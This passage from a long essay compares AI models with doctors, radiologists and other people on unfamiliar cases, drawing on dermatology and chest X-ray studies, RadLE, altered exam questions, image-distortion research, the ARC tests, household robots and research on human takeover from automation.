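The 2019 contest removed that safeguard. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. Sixty-four teams trained programs on eight conditions. The test also included other conditions, mostly scars and inflammatory diseases such as eczema, which the programs were supposed to label as none of the eight. Eighteen dermatologists diagnosed a sample of the test photographs. The top three programs did better than the dermatologists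 on most of the eight conditions. For example, they recognised 91% of basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, while the dermatologists recognised 70%. But on the conditions absent from training, the dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the programs 6%.

The 25 best programs classified 47% of these untrained conditions as cancer. The most common wrong answer was basal cell carcinoma, probably because it is pink, like scars and inflamed skin. The winning team had expected this problem and trained its program on extra pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin, but the top program still recognised only 1.6% of the untrained conditions.

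This result shows that a person can be useful when a program's list of possible answers is too short. It isn't evidence that people cope with conditions unfamiliar to them, because eczema and scars are routine for a dermatologist. The dermatologists still got about three-quarters of these photographs wrong, perhaps because they couldn't examine the patient and didn't know how often such conditions would appear.

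In the 2019 contest, the best program's accuracy was 82.0% on photographs from Vienna and 58.8% on photographs from Barcelona. Accuracy was lower on the Barcelona photographs because they were harder and more like those of an ordinary clinic. The hospital was not unfamiliar, since the programs had trained on photographs from both cities.

Both contests are now old, and newer models are not always tested on newer cases. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, for example, reports a study in which doctors used a recent model on the same 1,511 photographs from 2018. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) provide a better guide to current systems in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. They tested a Google model that could choose between 419 skin conditions on patients from 22 Californian clinics that had contributed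 no data to the model. Stanford dermatologists had diagnosed the same patients. An answer counted as correct if its first three suggestions included the reference diagnosis, which came from a panel of dermatologists.

| Correct within three suggestions | Model | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' photographs, original model | 74% | 79% |
| Patients' own photographs, original model | 71% | 87% |
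| Clinicians' photographs, adjusted model | 86% | 78% |
| Patients' own photographs, adjusted model | 84% | 87% |

The model's main difficulty was that the new clinics had a different mix of diseases from its training data, with more infections such as shingles and ringworm and fewer cases of acne, eczema and moles. When Rikhye and colleagues selected cases to match the training mix, the model's accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points. The camera and the photographer had little effect on its accuracy.

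For the last two rows, the researchers retrained only the final layer of the network, using a fifth of the new cases and favouring conditions that had been scarce in training. They then corrected the model's estimates of how common each type of condition was. This was enough for the model to outperform the dermatologists on photographs taken by clinicians and almost match them on those taken by patients.

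These clinics were unfamiliar to the model but presumably not to the Stanford dermatologists who advised them. A fairer test of adaptability would send the dermatologists to an unfamiliar region too. This kind of adjustment also requires examples with known diagnoses, which a hospital can collect for ringworm but not for a disease that has just appeared.

When programs are tested alone, results vary widely with the program and the diseases. The small model in *NeuroPlast* was trained on photographs from Vienna, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on photographs from Barcelona, where it found fewer than one melanoma in five. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* reports 96 correct answers out of 100 at a hospital that supplied no training data, but the program only had to distinguish hives, shingles and cellulitis, a skin infection. For prostate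 cancer, *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports that AI can match experts across countries but does far worse when a hospital's scans are poor. To know whether a radiologist should take over in those hospitals, we would need radiologists' scores on the same poor scans.

### Rare conditions on chest X-rays

Some radiologists have argued that their jobs are safe because they know the "long tail", the many diseases that are each uncommon but together affect a lot of patients. A program that learns from labelled examples has few to work with when a disease is rare, while a person may need only one or two. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument with 227 radiologists, 324 chest X-rays and 79 conditions.

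The researchers compared the radiologists with two programs. CheXpert was trained on X-rays labelled for 12 conditions and could recognise only those 12. CheXzero was trained to match about 377,000 X-rays to radiologists' reports on them, without separate disease labels. It can therefore assess any condition named in words, by computing whether the X-ray more closely matches a sentence saying the condition is present or one saying it is absent.

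Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured agreement with a panel of chest specialists. For each condition, they calculated

$$C = \Pr\left(p_i > p_j \mid \bar{p}_i > \bar{p}_j\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a radiologist or program gives for the condition in X-ray $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the panel's average. In words, $C$ is how often someone ranks two X-rays in the same order as the panel. Perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

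The radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero 0.67. CheXpert averaged 0.72 on its 12 conditions, but if it has to guess on the other 67, its average across all 79 falls below 0.54. Agarwal and colleagues divided CheXpert's 12 conditions into three groups by how common they were. CheXpert did much worse on the least common group, as the long-tail argument predicts for programs that need labels. CheXzero's scores depended less on how common a condition was, and it beat the radiologists in all three groups.

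This is good evidence that rarity alone no longer gives radiologists an advantage, but there are reasons to doubt that the gap is as large as it looks. If a radiologist gives two X-rays the same probability, the pair counts as half right. Suppose a radiologist sees no sign of a rare condition in most X-rays and gives them all 0%, so that 80% of the pairs are ties. If they rank 90% of the remaining pairs correctly, their score is

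$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

which is the radiologists' actual average. A program that produces a slightly different number for every X-ray avoids ties, and it gains credit for ordering X-rays that a doctor would treat identically.

The test also contained few clear examples of rare disease. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel judged no X-ray more likely than not to show the condition. The least common of the three groups included any condition present in under 2% of the X-rays, which is not very rare by medical standards. So the study shows that CheXzero ranked small risks more like specialists do, but it does not show that CheXzero can detect a disease that affects one patient in 10,000. A hospital would also have to decide how high a score should lead to treatment, which is hard for a disease it seldom sees. The researchers note that some conclusions change with a different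 measure of accuracy.

Pathologists also had trouble with Spitz tumours, uncommon skin growths that can look like melanoma under a microscope. In *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors*, a program told the two apart with 89% accuracy, while four experienced pathologists averaged 77%. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the four. The program had trained on Spitz tumours, so they may have been more familiar to it than to the pathologists.

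Patients with several diseases pose a different problem, because each disease is familiar but the combination is rare. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) describes a comparison on 2,040 chest X-rays in which 72 radiologists and four commercial tools missed findings at similar rates, but the tools raised more false alarms. The radiological society says most earlier tests had checked only for the presence or absence of a single disease.

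### Hard scans and false confidence

CheXzero and the skin programs are specialist systems, but general models can also analyze scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five general models on 50 difficult cases. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

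The selection of cases favoured the radiologists. Two of them chose the 50 cases from a larger collection, accepting only those that had a single clear diagnosis and were of a kind both had seen in the past five years. The cases were hard, but experienced radiologists could be expected to know them, and not all of the diseases were rare. One was acute appendicitis, which GPT-5 misdiagnosed, after switching between several diagnoses, as intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next.

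The models improved quickly. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its website and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The model also recognised the appendicitis. It is less certain whether it surpassed the trainees. The original paper gives them 57% on CT scans, 58% on MRI scans and 53% on X-rays, which would average about 56% rather than 45%. By that calculation, Gemini 3.0 Pro roughly matched them.

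In 2026 the same laboratory released a version with 200 cases, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly level with the expert radiologists on accuracy, but the main score now also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

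A maximum of 2,000 points over 200 cases is ten points per case. Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 cases correctly. One answers every case with full confidence, gaining 1,200 points and losing 800, for a total of 400. The other says "I don't know" in 60 of the remaining 80 cases and gets 20 wrong, for a total of 1,000. Both make the same number of correct diagnoses, but only the second reader flags cases for a colleague to check.

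Several models would have scored much better by answering less often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases to pass on to a radiologist, though it wasn't the most accurate. So by 2026 the experts' remaining advantage over the models in this test was mostly in knowing when they might be wrong about these scans. Some of those models already have successors.

### Exam questions with a twist

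Language models have done well on written medical exams for years, and several researchers have asked whether the models understand the questions or only recognise them. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". Every model they tested did worse on the altered questions. The drop ranged from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, to about 38 for an older type of model.

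A model that has only learned which answer usually goes with which symptoms would fail this test, because the usual answer is missing. But the change also makes the question harder for anyone. An examinee can answer the original question by seeing that one option fits best, but has to reject every option offered to answer the altered one. Someone who correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time will reject all three only 73% of the time. Bedi and colleagues didn't test any people, so their result doesn't show that doctors' scores would have fallen less.

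The mARC-QA test, also from 2025, did include physicians. Its questions resemble standard exam questions, but each has a detail that makes the standard answer wrong. These details are meant to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops someone from noticing that a problem needs a different one. The physicians did better than leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, and the models were often confident in their wrong answers. However, psychologists discovered this effect in people. In the 1940s, Abraham Luchins found that people who had solved a series of puzzles by a long method kept using it when a much shorter one would do.

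Liam McCoy and colleagues compared models with medical students, trainee doctors and senior physicians on script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds one new fact. The test-taker rates how far that fact should lower or raise suspicion of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experts answers first, and each answer earns credit in proportion to how many of them chose it. If six experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, then +1 earns a full mark, 0 earns half a mark and +2 earns a sixth of a mark.

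The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not perform as well as senior trainees and physicians. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom rated a fact as making no difference. Physicians have an advantage here because other physicians' opinions determine the correct answers. Still, the same preference for extreme answers lowered later models' scores on RadLE.

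All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, well before the jump on ARC-AGI-3, so the results are weak evidence about current models. *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer test that gave 29 written patient cases to 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The Decoder mentions a study of 21 models from the same month, which concluded that they weren't ready for clinical use without supervision. That is a judgement about safety, and a model that isn't safe to use unsupervised can still be more accurate than the average doctor.

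### Models that beat doctors on difficult real cases

Models did far better than doctors in the stepwise test by Nori and colleagues, in which the doctor or model has to request each finding. On 56 recent cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 21 experienced doctors gave the right diagnosis about 20% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 was right in about 79% of cases. Software that made a model play several roles, like a panel of doctors, raised the figure to as much as 86%.

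The doctors were generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists, and they weren't allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague. A model's training, in effect, already covers the reference books. The comparison is a fair test of unaided knowledge, but a doctor with an unusual patient would normally search the literature, so the human score underestimates how well doctors do in ordinary practice.

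The journal also publishes cases because they are unusual, which rewards anyone who is quick to suspect a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000 and causes a certain set of symptoms in 90% of those who have it, while the same symptoms appear in 1% of everyone else. The chance that a patient with these symptoms has the disease is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

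A doctor who first suspects a more common condition is right more than 99 times out of 100, but this sensible habit looks like a mistake in a collection that contains only the cases where it fails.

Emergency department cases avoid this problem because nobody chose them for their rarity. In 2025 researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital gave o1 and two senior physicians the written records of nearly 80 such patients. Using only the information available on arrival, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it about two-thirds of the time, and the physicians did so about half the time. According to The Decoder, AMIE and MIRA, more recent systems for consultations and health records, have performed about as well as general practitioners in simulations.

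The results on real cases are compatible with those on altered questions. An unusual disease may be new to the doctor, but a general model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it. An altered exam question changes one detail of something that appeared thousands of times in that data, which is more like moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels. The real cases are better evidence about whether a doctor or a model should diagnose a puzzling patient, because they weren't rewritten to mislead a model. The altered questions suggest that a model may misdiagnose the rare patient who closely resembles a textbook case but has something else.

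### Why programs and doctors go wrong

Some programs learn shortcuts tied to a hospital's equipment. For example, a hospital might X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine. If 40% of those patients have pneumonia, compared with 5% of those who walk to the main X-ray room, a program can improve its score by learning to recognize the portable machine's images. In a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the same program would raise many false alarms. The Atari programs that tracked the opponent's paddle in Pong failed for the same reason.

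The 2019 skin contest contained a likely example. On photographs from one imaging system, the 25 best programs correctly recognised 99% of moles but not a single melanoma. Combalia and colleagues think this reflects the numbers of moles and melanomas from each source. If nearly every picture from that system showed a mole, guessing "mole" would nearly always be right. That source probably had very few melanomas, so missing them all lowered the programs' contest scores only slightly, but it would matter a great deal to the patients.

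Programs also rely on what a disease usually looks like. Most melanomas are brown or black, and the leading programs recognised 71% of those but only 46% of melanomas without pigment. They identified about four-fifths of moles overall but only 35% of moles with a crust. Training data can make this worse. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that developers often leave out blurred or dark images and cases on which experts disagree, so programs are trained on the cases doctors find easiest. One radiologist told the magazine about a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

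Doctors also struggle with rare diseases, in large part because they get little practice with them. Suppose a family doctor looks after 2,000 people for 35 years, and a disease develops in one person in 100,000 each year. The doctor would see 0.7 cases on average, and about half of such doctors would never see one. Those who do may diagnose a more common illness and then attribute later symptoms to it. Doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, so they may learn nothing from a missed case.

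A doctor who sees the patient in person has information that a test on images leaves out. In *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant*, from 2020, the doctors treating the patients identified the exact skin condition in 68% of cases and the program in 49%. In a separate test, where 44 dermatologists had only images and had to decide whether a growth was malignant, the program did about as well as they did. The tasks differed, so the patient's presence may not explain the whole difference. But Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar found in an experiment that radiologists also made better judgements when they received information about the patient along with the X-ray. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the person has relevant information that the program lacks. A doctor who checks a program's answers using only the same images loses most of that advantage.

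## Whether the human advantage shrinks as models improve

The best model's accuracy on Radiology's Last Exam rose from 30% to nearly the level of expert radiologists in about a year. For some other kinds of change, researchers have given the same test to several generations of models, so the record is longer.

### Distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three leading image-recognition networks on photographs distorted in twelve ways. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose between 16 categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. They did about as well as the networks when only the colours changed, slightly better at low contrast, and much better when the pictures were blurred, rotated or noisy; in strong noise, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

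The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on. With "uniform" noise, which makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker, people recognised 46% of the pictures at one medium setting, while a network trained on that noise recognised more than 70%. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Even networks that did well on eight kinds of picture after training on them recognised only 11% to 14% of a ninth kind, where guessing would get 6% right. In 2018 it looked as if engineers would have to foresee every distortion.

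Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). Two models beat people on average. The best models did better than people on 12 sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

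Larger training sets made the most difference. The older networks had learned from about a million pictures, and the best new ones from 14 million to 940 million. Some more sophisticated methods did little or even harmed performance. For example, networks trained to resist pictures designed to fool them became worse at handling pictures with ordinary damage, and turning a picture on its side cut their accuracy by 50%.

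The gap between people and models has since narrowed on shape and texture too. When an object's shape and texture conflict, people identify it by shape 96% of the time, while most networks do so only 20% to 30% of the time. A very large Google model from 2023 reached 87%.

A model that matches people on average can still make different mistakes, which is useful if a person is checking its answers. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

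$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $o$ is the share of pictures that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 pictures, so $e$ is 0.68. The person gets 16 of the 20 pictures that the model gets wrong if their errors are unrelated ($\kappa = 0$), but 12 if $\kappa$ is 0.25.

More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people led, but not on the 12 where models led. On those five sets, people therefore had less to correct as models improved, because the models made fewer mistakes and people were more likely to make the remaining ones too.

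These comparisons limited people to a fifth of a second because the networks process a picture in a single pass. In a 2025 study by Netta Ollikka, Stéphane Deny and colleagues, people who had enough time recognised objects in unusual poses very well. Almost all the networks and general models did poorly, though Google's Gemini 1.5 was an exception. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks. An operator studying a camera image may therefore do better than the machines, while a driver glancing at an overturned lorry may not. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

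### Better at adapting, or just better?

A new model may do better on distorted pictures only because it is better at recognising pictures in general. Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues designed to remove this effect, splits the improvement from an old model to a new one into two parts:

$$\mathrm{acc}_2^{\text{new}} - \mathrm{acc}_2^{\text{old}} = \left[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1^{\text{new}}) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1^{\text{old}})\right] + \left[\rho^{\text{new}} - \rho^{\text{old}}\right]$$

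As before, $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are accuracy before and after the shift, $\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$ is the typical accuracy after the shift for models with that $\mathrm{acc}_1$, and $\rho$ is how far $\mathrm{acc}_2$ exceeds that typical accuracy. The first bracket is the gain we would expect from better performance overall, and the second is the gain from better adaptation. Suppose that between two generations of models, accuracy rises from 76% to 88% in clear weather and from 50% to 74% in fog. If models that score 76% in clear weather typically score 50% in fog, and those that score 88% typically score 68%, then 18 of the 24 points gained in fog come from better performance overall and six from better adaptation.

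OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, and an older network, ResNet-101, both recognised 76.2% of ordinary test photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 25.2%. Because the two did equally well on ordinary photographs, the whole 35-point difference on sketches is a difference in effective robustness.

But effective robustness can't show whether the new conditions were unfamiliar to the model. CLIP learned from 400 million web pictures, which must have included many sketches. Similarly, a car might cope with fog because it adapts well or because it has seen a lot of fog. A passenger wouldn't care which, but the difference matters for the next condition, which may not be in anybody's data.

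### How long each ARC test lasted

The ARC tests were meant to prevent this kind of preparation by using puzzles and games that no model had seen. According to ARC Prize, the second test came out on 24 March 2025 and the third on 25 March 2026. The table shows how long each test lasted before a machine's score passed a typical person's.

| Test | Released | Typical person | First machine score above that | Time |
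|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 64% | 76%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 53% or lower | 54%, December 2025 | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | about 48% | 63%, September 2026 | 5 months |

These times are approximate, partly because the human figures for the first and third tests come from public puzzles and games, while the machine scores come from private ones. A stricter standard, such as the best of a group of people, would make the times longer.

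Scores have risen just as fast in the contest for outside developers, even though entries must run without internet access. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

One explanation is that machines are acquiring the ability these tests measure. Enlarging language models raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 only slightly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the latest models did poorly on that test if they had to answer without reasoning first. Scores rose when models began to reason before answering, and the same general method then helped on the two later tests.

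The other explanation is that developers train models for each test, which narrows the gap between people and models until a new test widens it again. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A model generates puzzles in the style of the test and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, nearly everything in the private test is close to something the model has practised. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their knowledge covered.

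The gap between people and models widened again when the test format changed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% to 75% of ARC-AGI-2, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, but scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The newer test's harsher scoring explains only part of that difference.

The shrinking times fit both explanations, since developers now spend far more on models and also focus more on these tests. A large gap at launch doesn't show which explanation is right either, because designers choose tasks that current models fail. A model's score on a new kind of test released after its training ended would be more informative. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. If models trained before its release do well on it, that would be strong evidence that they have acquired a general ability.

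Mathematical results from 2026 favour the first explanation. In its December results, ARC Prize cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, which no model could have memorised. However, *ARC-AGI-3* had said in April that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can check answers exactly, and mathematics meets both conditions. The paper added that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field. That seems overstated, given how much doctors struggle with diseases they have never seen.

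Under the second explanation, people would still have a role as a fallback even if developers eventually closed every gap. A new fault in a chemical plant has to be handled the first time it happens, which leaves no time for five months of retraining.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Language models learned from a huge amount of existing text. No comparable record exists of how physical tasks feel, such as pulling open a sticky drawer, so robots are a good test of whether the trend extends to physical work.

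In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published results for π0.5, a model that controls two-armed wheeled robots. The company trained it on about 400 hours of household work by such robots in roughly 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. It then had the model tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The more homes the model had trained in, the better it did in new ones. With about 100, it did almost as well as a version that had also trained on data from the test homes.

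The drop in the robot's performance from familiar to unfamiliar homes had nearly disappeared, but the robot was still much less capable than most adults, though Physical Intelligence didn't time people doing the same chores. It sometimes couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. In another test, a person chose each step, such as which object to pick up next, while the model moved the arms. The robot did at least as well when the model chose the steps itself, which suggests that its main weakness was carrying them out.

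A later version, from November 2025, also learned from its own attempts and from the corrections of people who stepped in, much as DAgger does. It folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

People do better than robots at household chores partly because they have better hands. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid household robot, and planned to have remote staff guide it through chores it couldn't yet do. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person controlled it remotely throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The robot's body and the remote link slow down anyone working through them, so the delay doesn't show that the operator was bad at adapting to an unfamiliar kitchen. Comparing a robot with a person standing in the kitchen therefore measures more than the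 ability to adapt.

People also have far more practice. A 20-year-old has spent about 117,000 waking hours handling objects and moving around rooms, nearly 300 times the length of the household recordings used to train π0.5. By Chollet's definition, the robot's modest skill may reflect fairly efficient learning. These results are from 2025, and robots may have improved a good deal since then, but their progress is not as clearly documented as progress on distorted photographs.

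### What each kind of improvement has helped with

More varied data has mostly helped with changed inputs, such as sketches, noise or the look of a new kitchen. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Madan, 2024) argues that variety matters separately from the amount of data and the design of the network, because a network learns from it to ignore differences that don't matter. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) found support for this when they tested several possible reasons for CLIP's robustness. The variety of its training pictures explained most of it, while the number of pictures and the use of captions explained little.

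That seems to conflict with the 2018 networks that mastered eight kinds of picture and failed on the ninth. But those eight were narrow, artificial changes to the same set of photographs, while pictures from the web differ in many ways. The web pictures probably also included some of the test conditions. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but few of the stranger distortions.

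Letting a system reason while it works on a task has helped most when the rules or the goal are new. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the refinement loop as the main advance of that year. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, tests it against feedback and revises it. A puzzle's worked examples provide this feedback, and a game provides it after every move. A car approaching a flooded road gets no feedback on whether the water is too deep until it drives in, so extra reasoning would have less feedback to use.

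Memory and tools have helped models with long tasks, where they have to remember what they have already learned. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games roughly tripled when its reasoning was preserved. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved both with and without its earlier reasoning, it used about half as much text when it could keep that reasoning, and ARC Prize found that these runs were 3.7 times faster overall. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won ARC Prize's best paper award for giving a model a complete record of a game and letting it search that record with code.

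None of this helps much when the dynamics change suddenly, as when a wing breaks. The best results there came from controllers that adjust their own settings in flight, which engineers had before the recent advances in language models. There is also little evidence of progress on rare combinations of events on the road. Waymo's average crash rate has stayed far below that of human drivers as its fleet has grown, but its cars kept entering closed lanes after a recall for driving into roadworks.

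## Whether a person who has been watching can take over

Almost everyone in the comparisons so far was in control from the start, so those results don't test Bainbridge's argument that watching a machine makes people worse at taking over. Researchers have tested the parts of that argument separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Noticing a change

By 1977 two experiments had produced opposite results on whether watching makes people worse at noticing faults. In Laurence Young's experiment, people took two to five times longer when watching than when steering to notice a change in how a vehicle responded. In Arye Ephrath's simulated landings, people missed fewer faults and noticed them sooner when an autopilot was steering.

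Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, suggested why either result was possible. A person who is steering knows what they have just told the vehicle to do, so an odd response is easier to notice. They can also feel their own hand starting to move differently. But steering takes attention, and a person who adapts well to a fault removes the visible error that would have revealed it. In the experiment by van Ham and colleagues, for example, pilots often adapted before they noticed a change.

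Wickens and Kessel had five student pilots either steer a cursor after a moving target or watch an autopilot do it about as accurately. About every half minute, the controls suddenly changed, and the students had six seconds to pull a trigger to report it. They reacted faster when steering but caught just under half of the changes, compared with about 70% when watching. They also gave slightly more false alarms when watching. The students seem to have waited for more evidence when they watched, which made them more accurate but slower.

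These students had practised both tasks, which may be why they watched so well. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) tested 18 people who either controlled a system or watched it. This time the people in control detected failures faster and more accurately. Practice at controlling made people better at watching later, but practice at watching didn't help them control. That supports Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand.

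We can't learn much about boredom from either result, because someone who expects a fault every half minute has little chance to stop paying attention. A real operator may wait months for a fault.

### Understanding what is happening

A person taking over from a machine has to understand the situation as well as notice that something is wrong. Psychologists call knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next "situation awareness". In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, until the program failed. Those with poorer situation awareness then took longer to decide by themselves. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people were passively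 receiving information instead of actively working through it.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in 2014. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a program that only displays a diagnosis and one that also chooses the remedy. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Leaving out ties, it is

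$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher and $D$ the number in which it scored lower.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average $\tau$ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
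| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

A value of +0.51 means that more automation gave the better result in roughly three-quarters of the pairs, and −0.34 means it did in about a third. Onnasch and colleagues compare this pattern to felling trees, since taller trees fall further. But the correlations measure how consistently performance rises or falls, not by how much, so they can't show whether the losses in rare failures outweigh the everyday gains.

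The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where automation went from presenting information to choosing or carrying out actions. There the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep making some of the decisions. However, the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, and the wider evidence is mixed. Four of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found no effect, and two found that it improved with more automation.

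Jamieson and Skraaning object more generally to using such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to a nuclear control room, but it doesn't show that operators there are unaffected.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

Driving researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver steers, brakes or puts their hands on the wheel. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather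 than only on a screen.

Driving well again takes much longer. In a simulator study that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. At motorway speed, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

A quick reaction can even be a bad sign. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. If a car maker advertises only short takeover times, those times could therefore mean that its drivers were rushed.

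Drivers' awareness of their surroundings also depends on what they do while the car drives itself. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that drivers who were doing something else were less aware than when driving manually. When researchers asked drivers to look out for objects, automation could improve their awareness, since they no longer had to steer. Results are also mixed for partial automation, where the driver has to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and that findings differ on whether workload changes.

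### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who thought more about unrelated things while the automation flew tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

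For pilots at least, the clumsiness at the controls that Bainbridge described may therefore be the less important part of the problem. After years of using the autopilot, a pilot can apparently still hold an aircraft steady but may struggle to work out where it is or what has failed. Pilots have to work out such things when they face an unfamiliar fault. The study didn't follow the same pilots over time, though, so it can't show how much skill each had lost.

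A 2025 medical study did compare performance before and after automation. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of skill within three months would be alarming.

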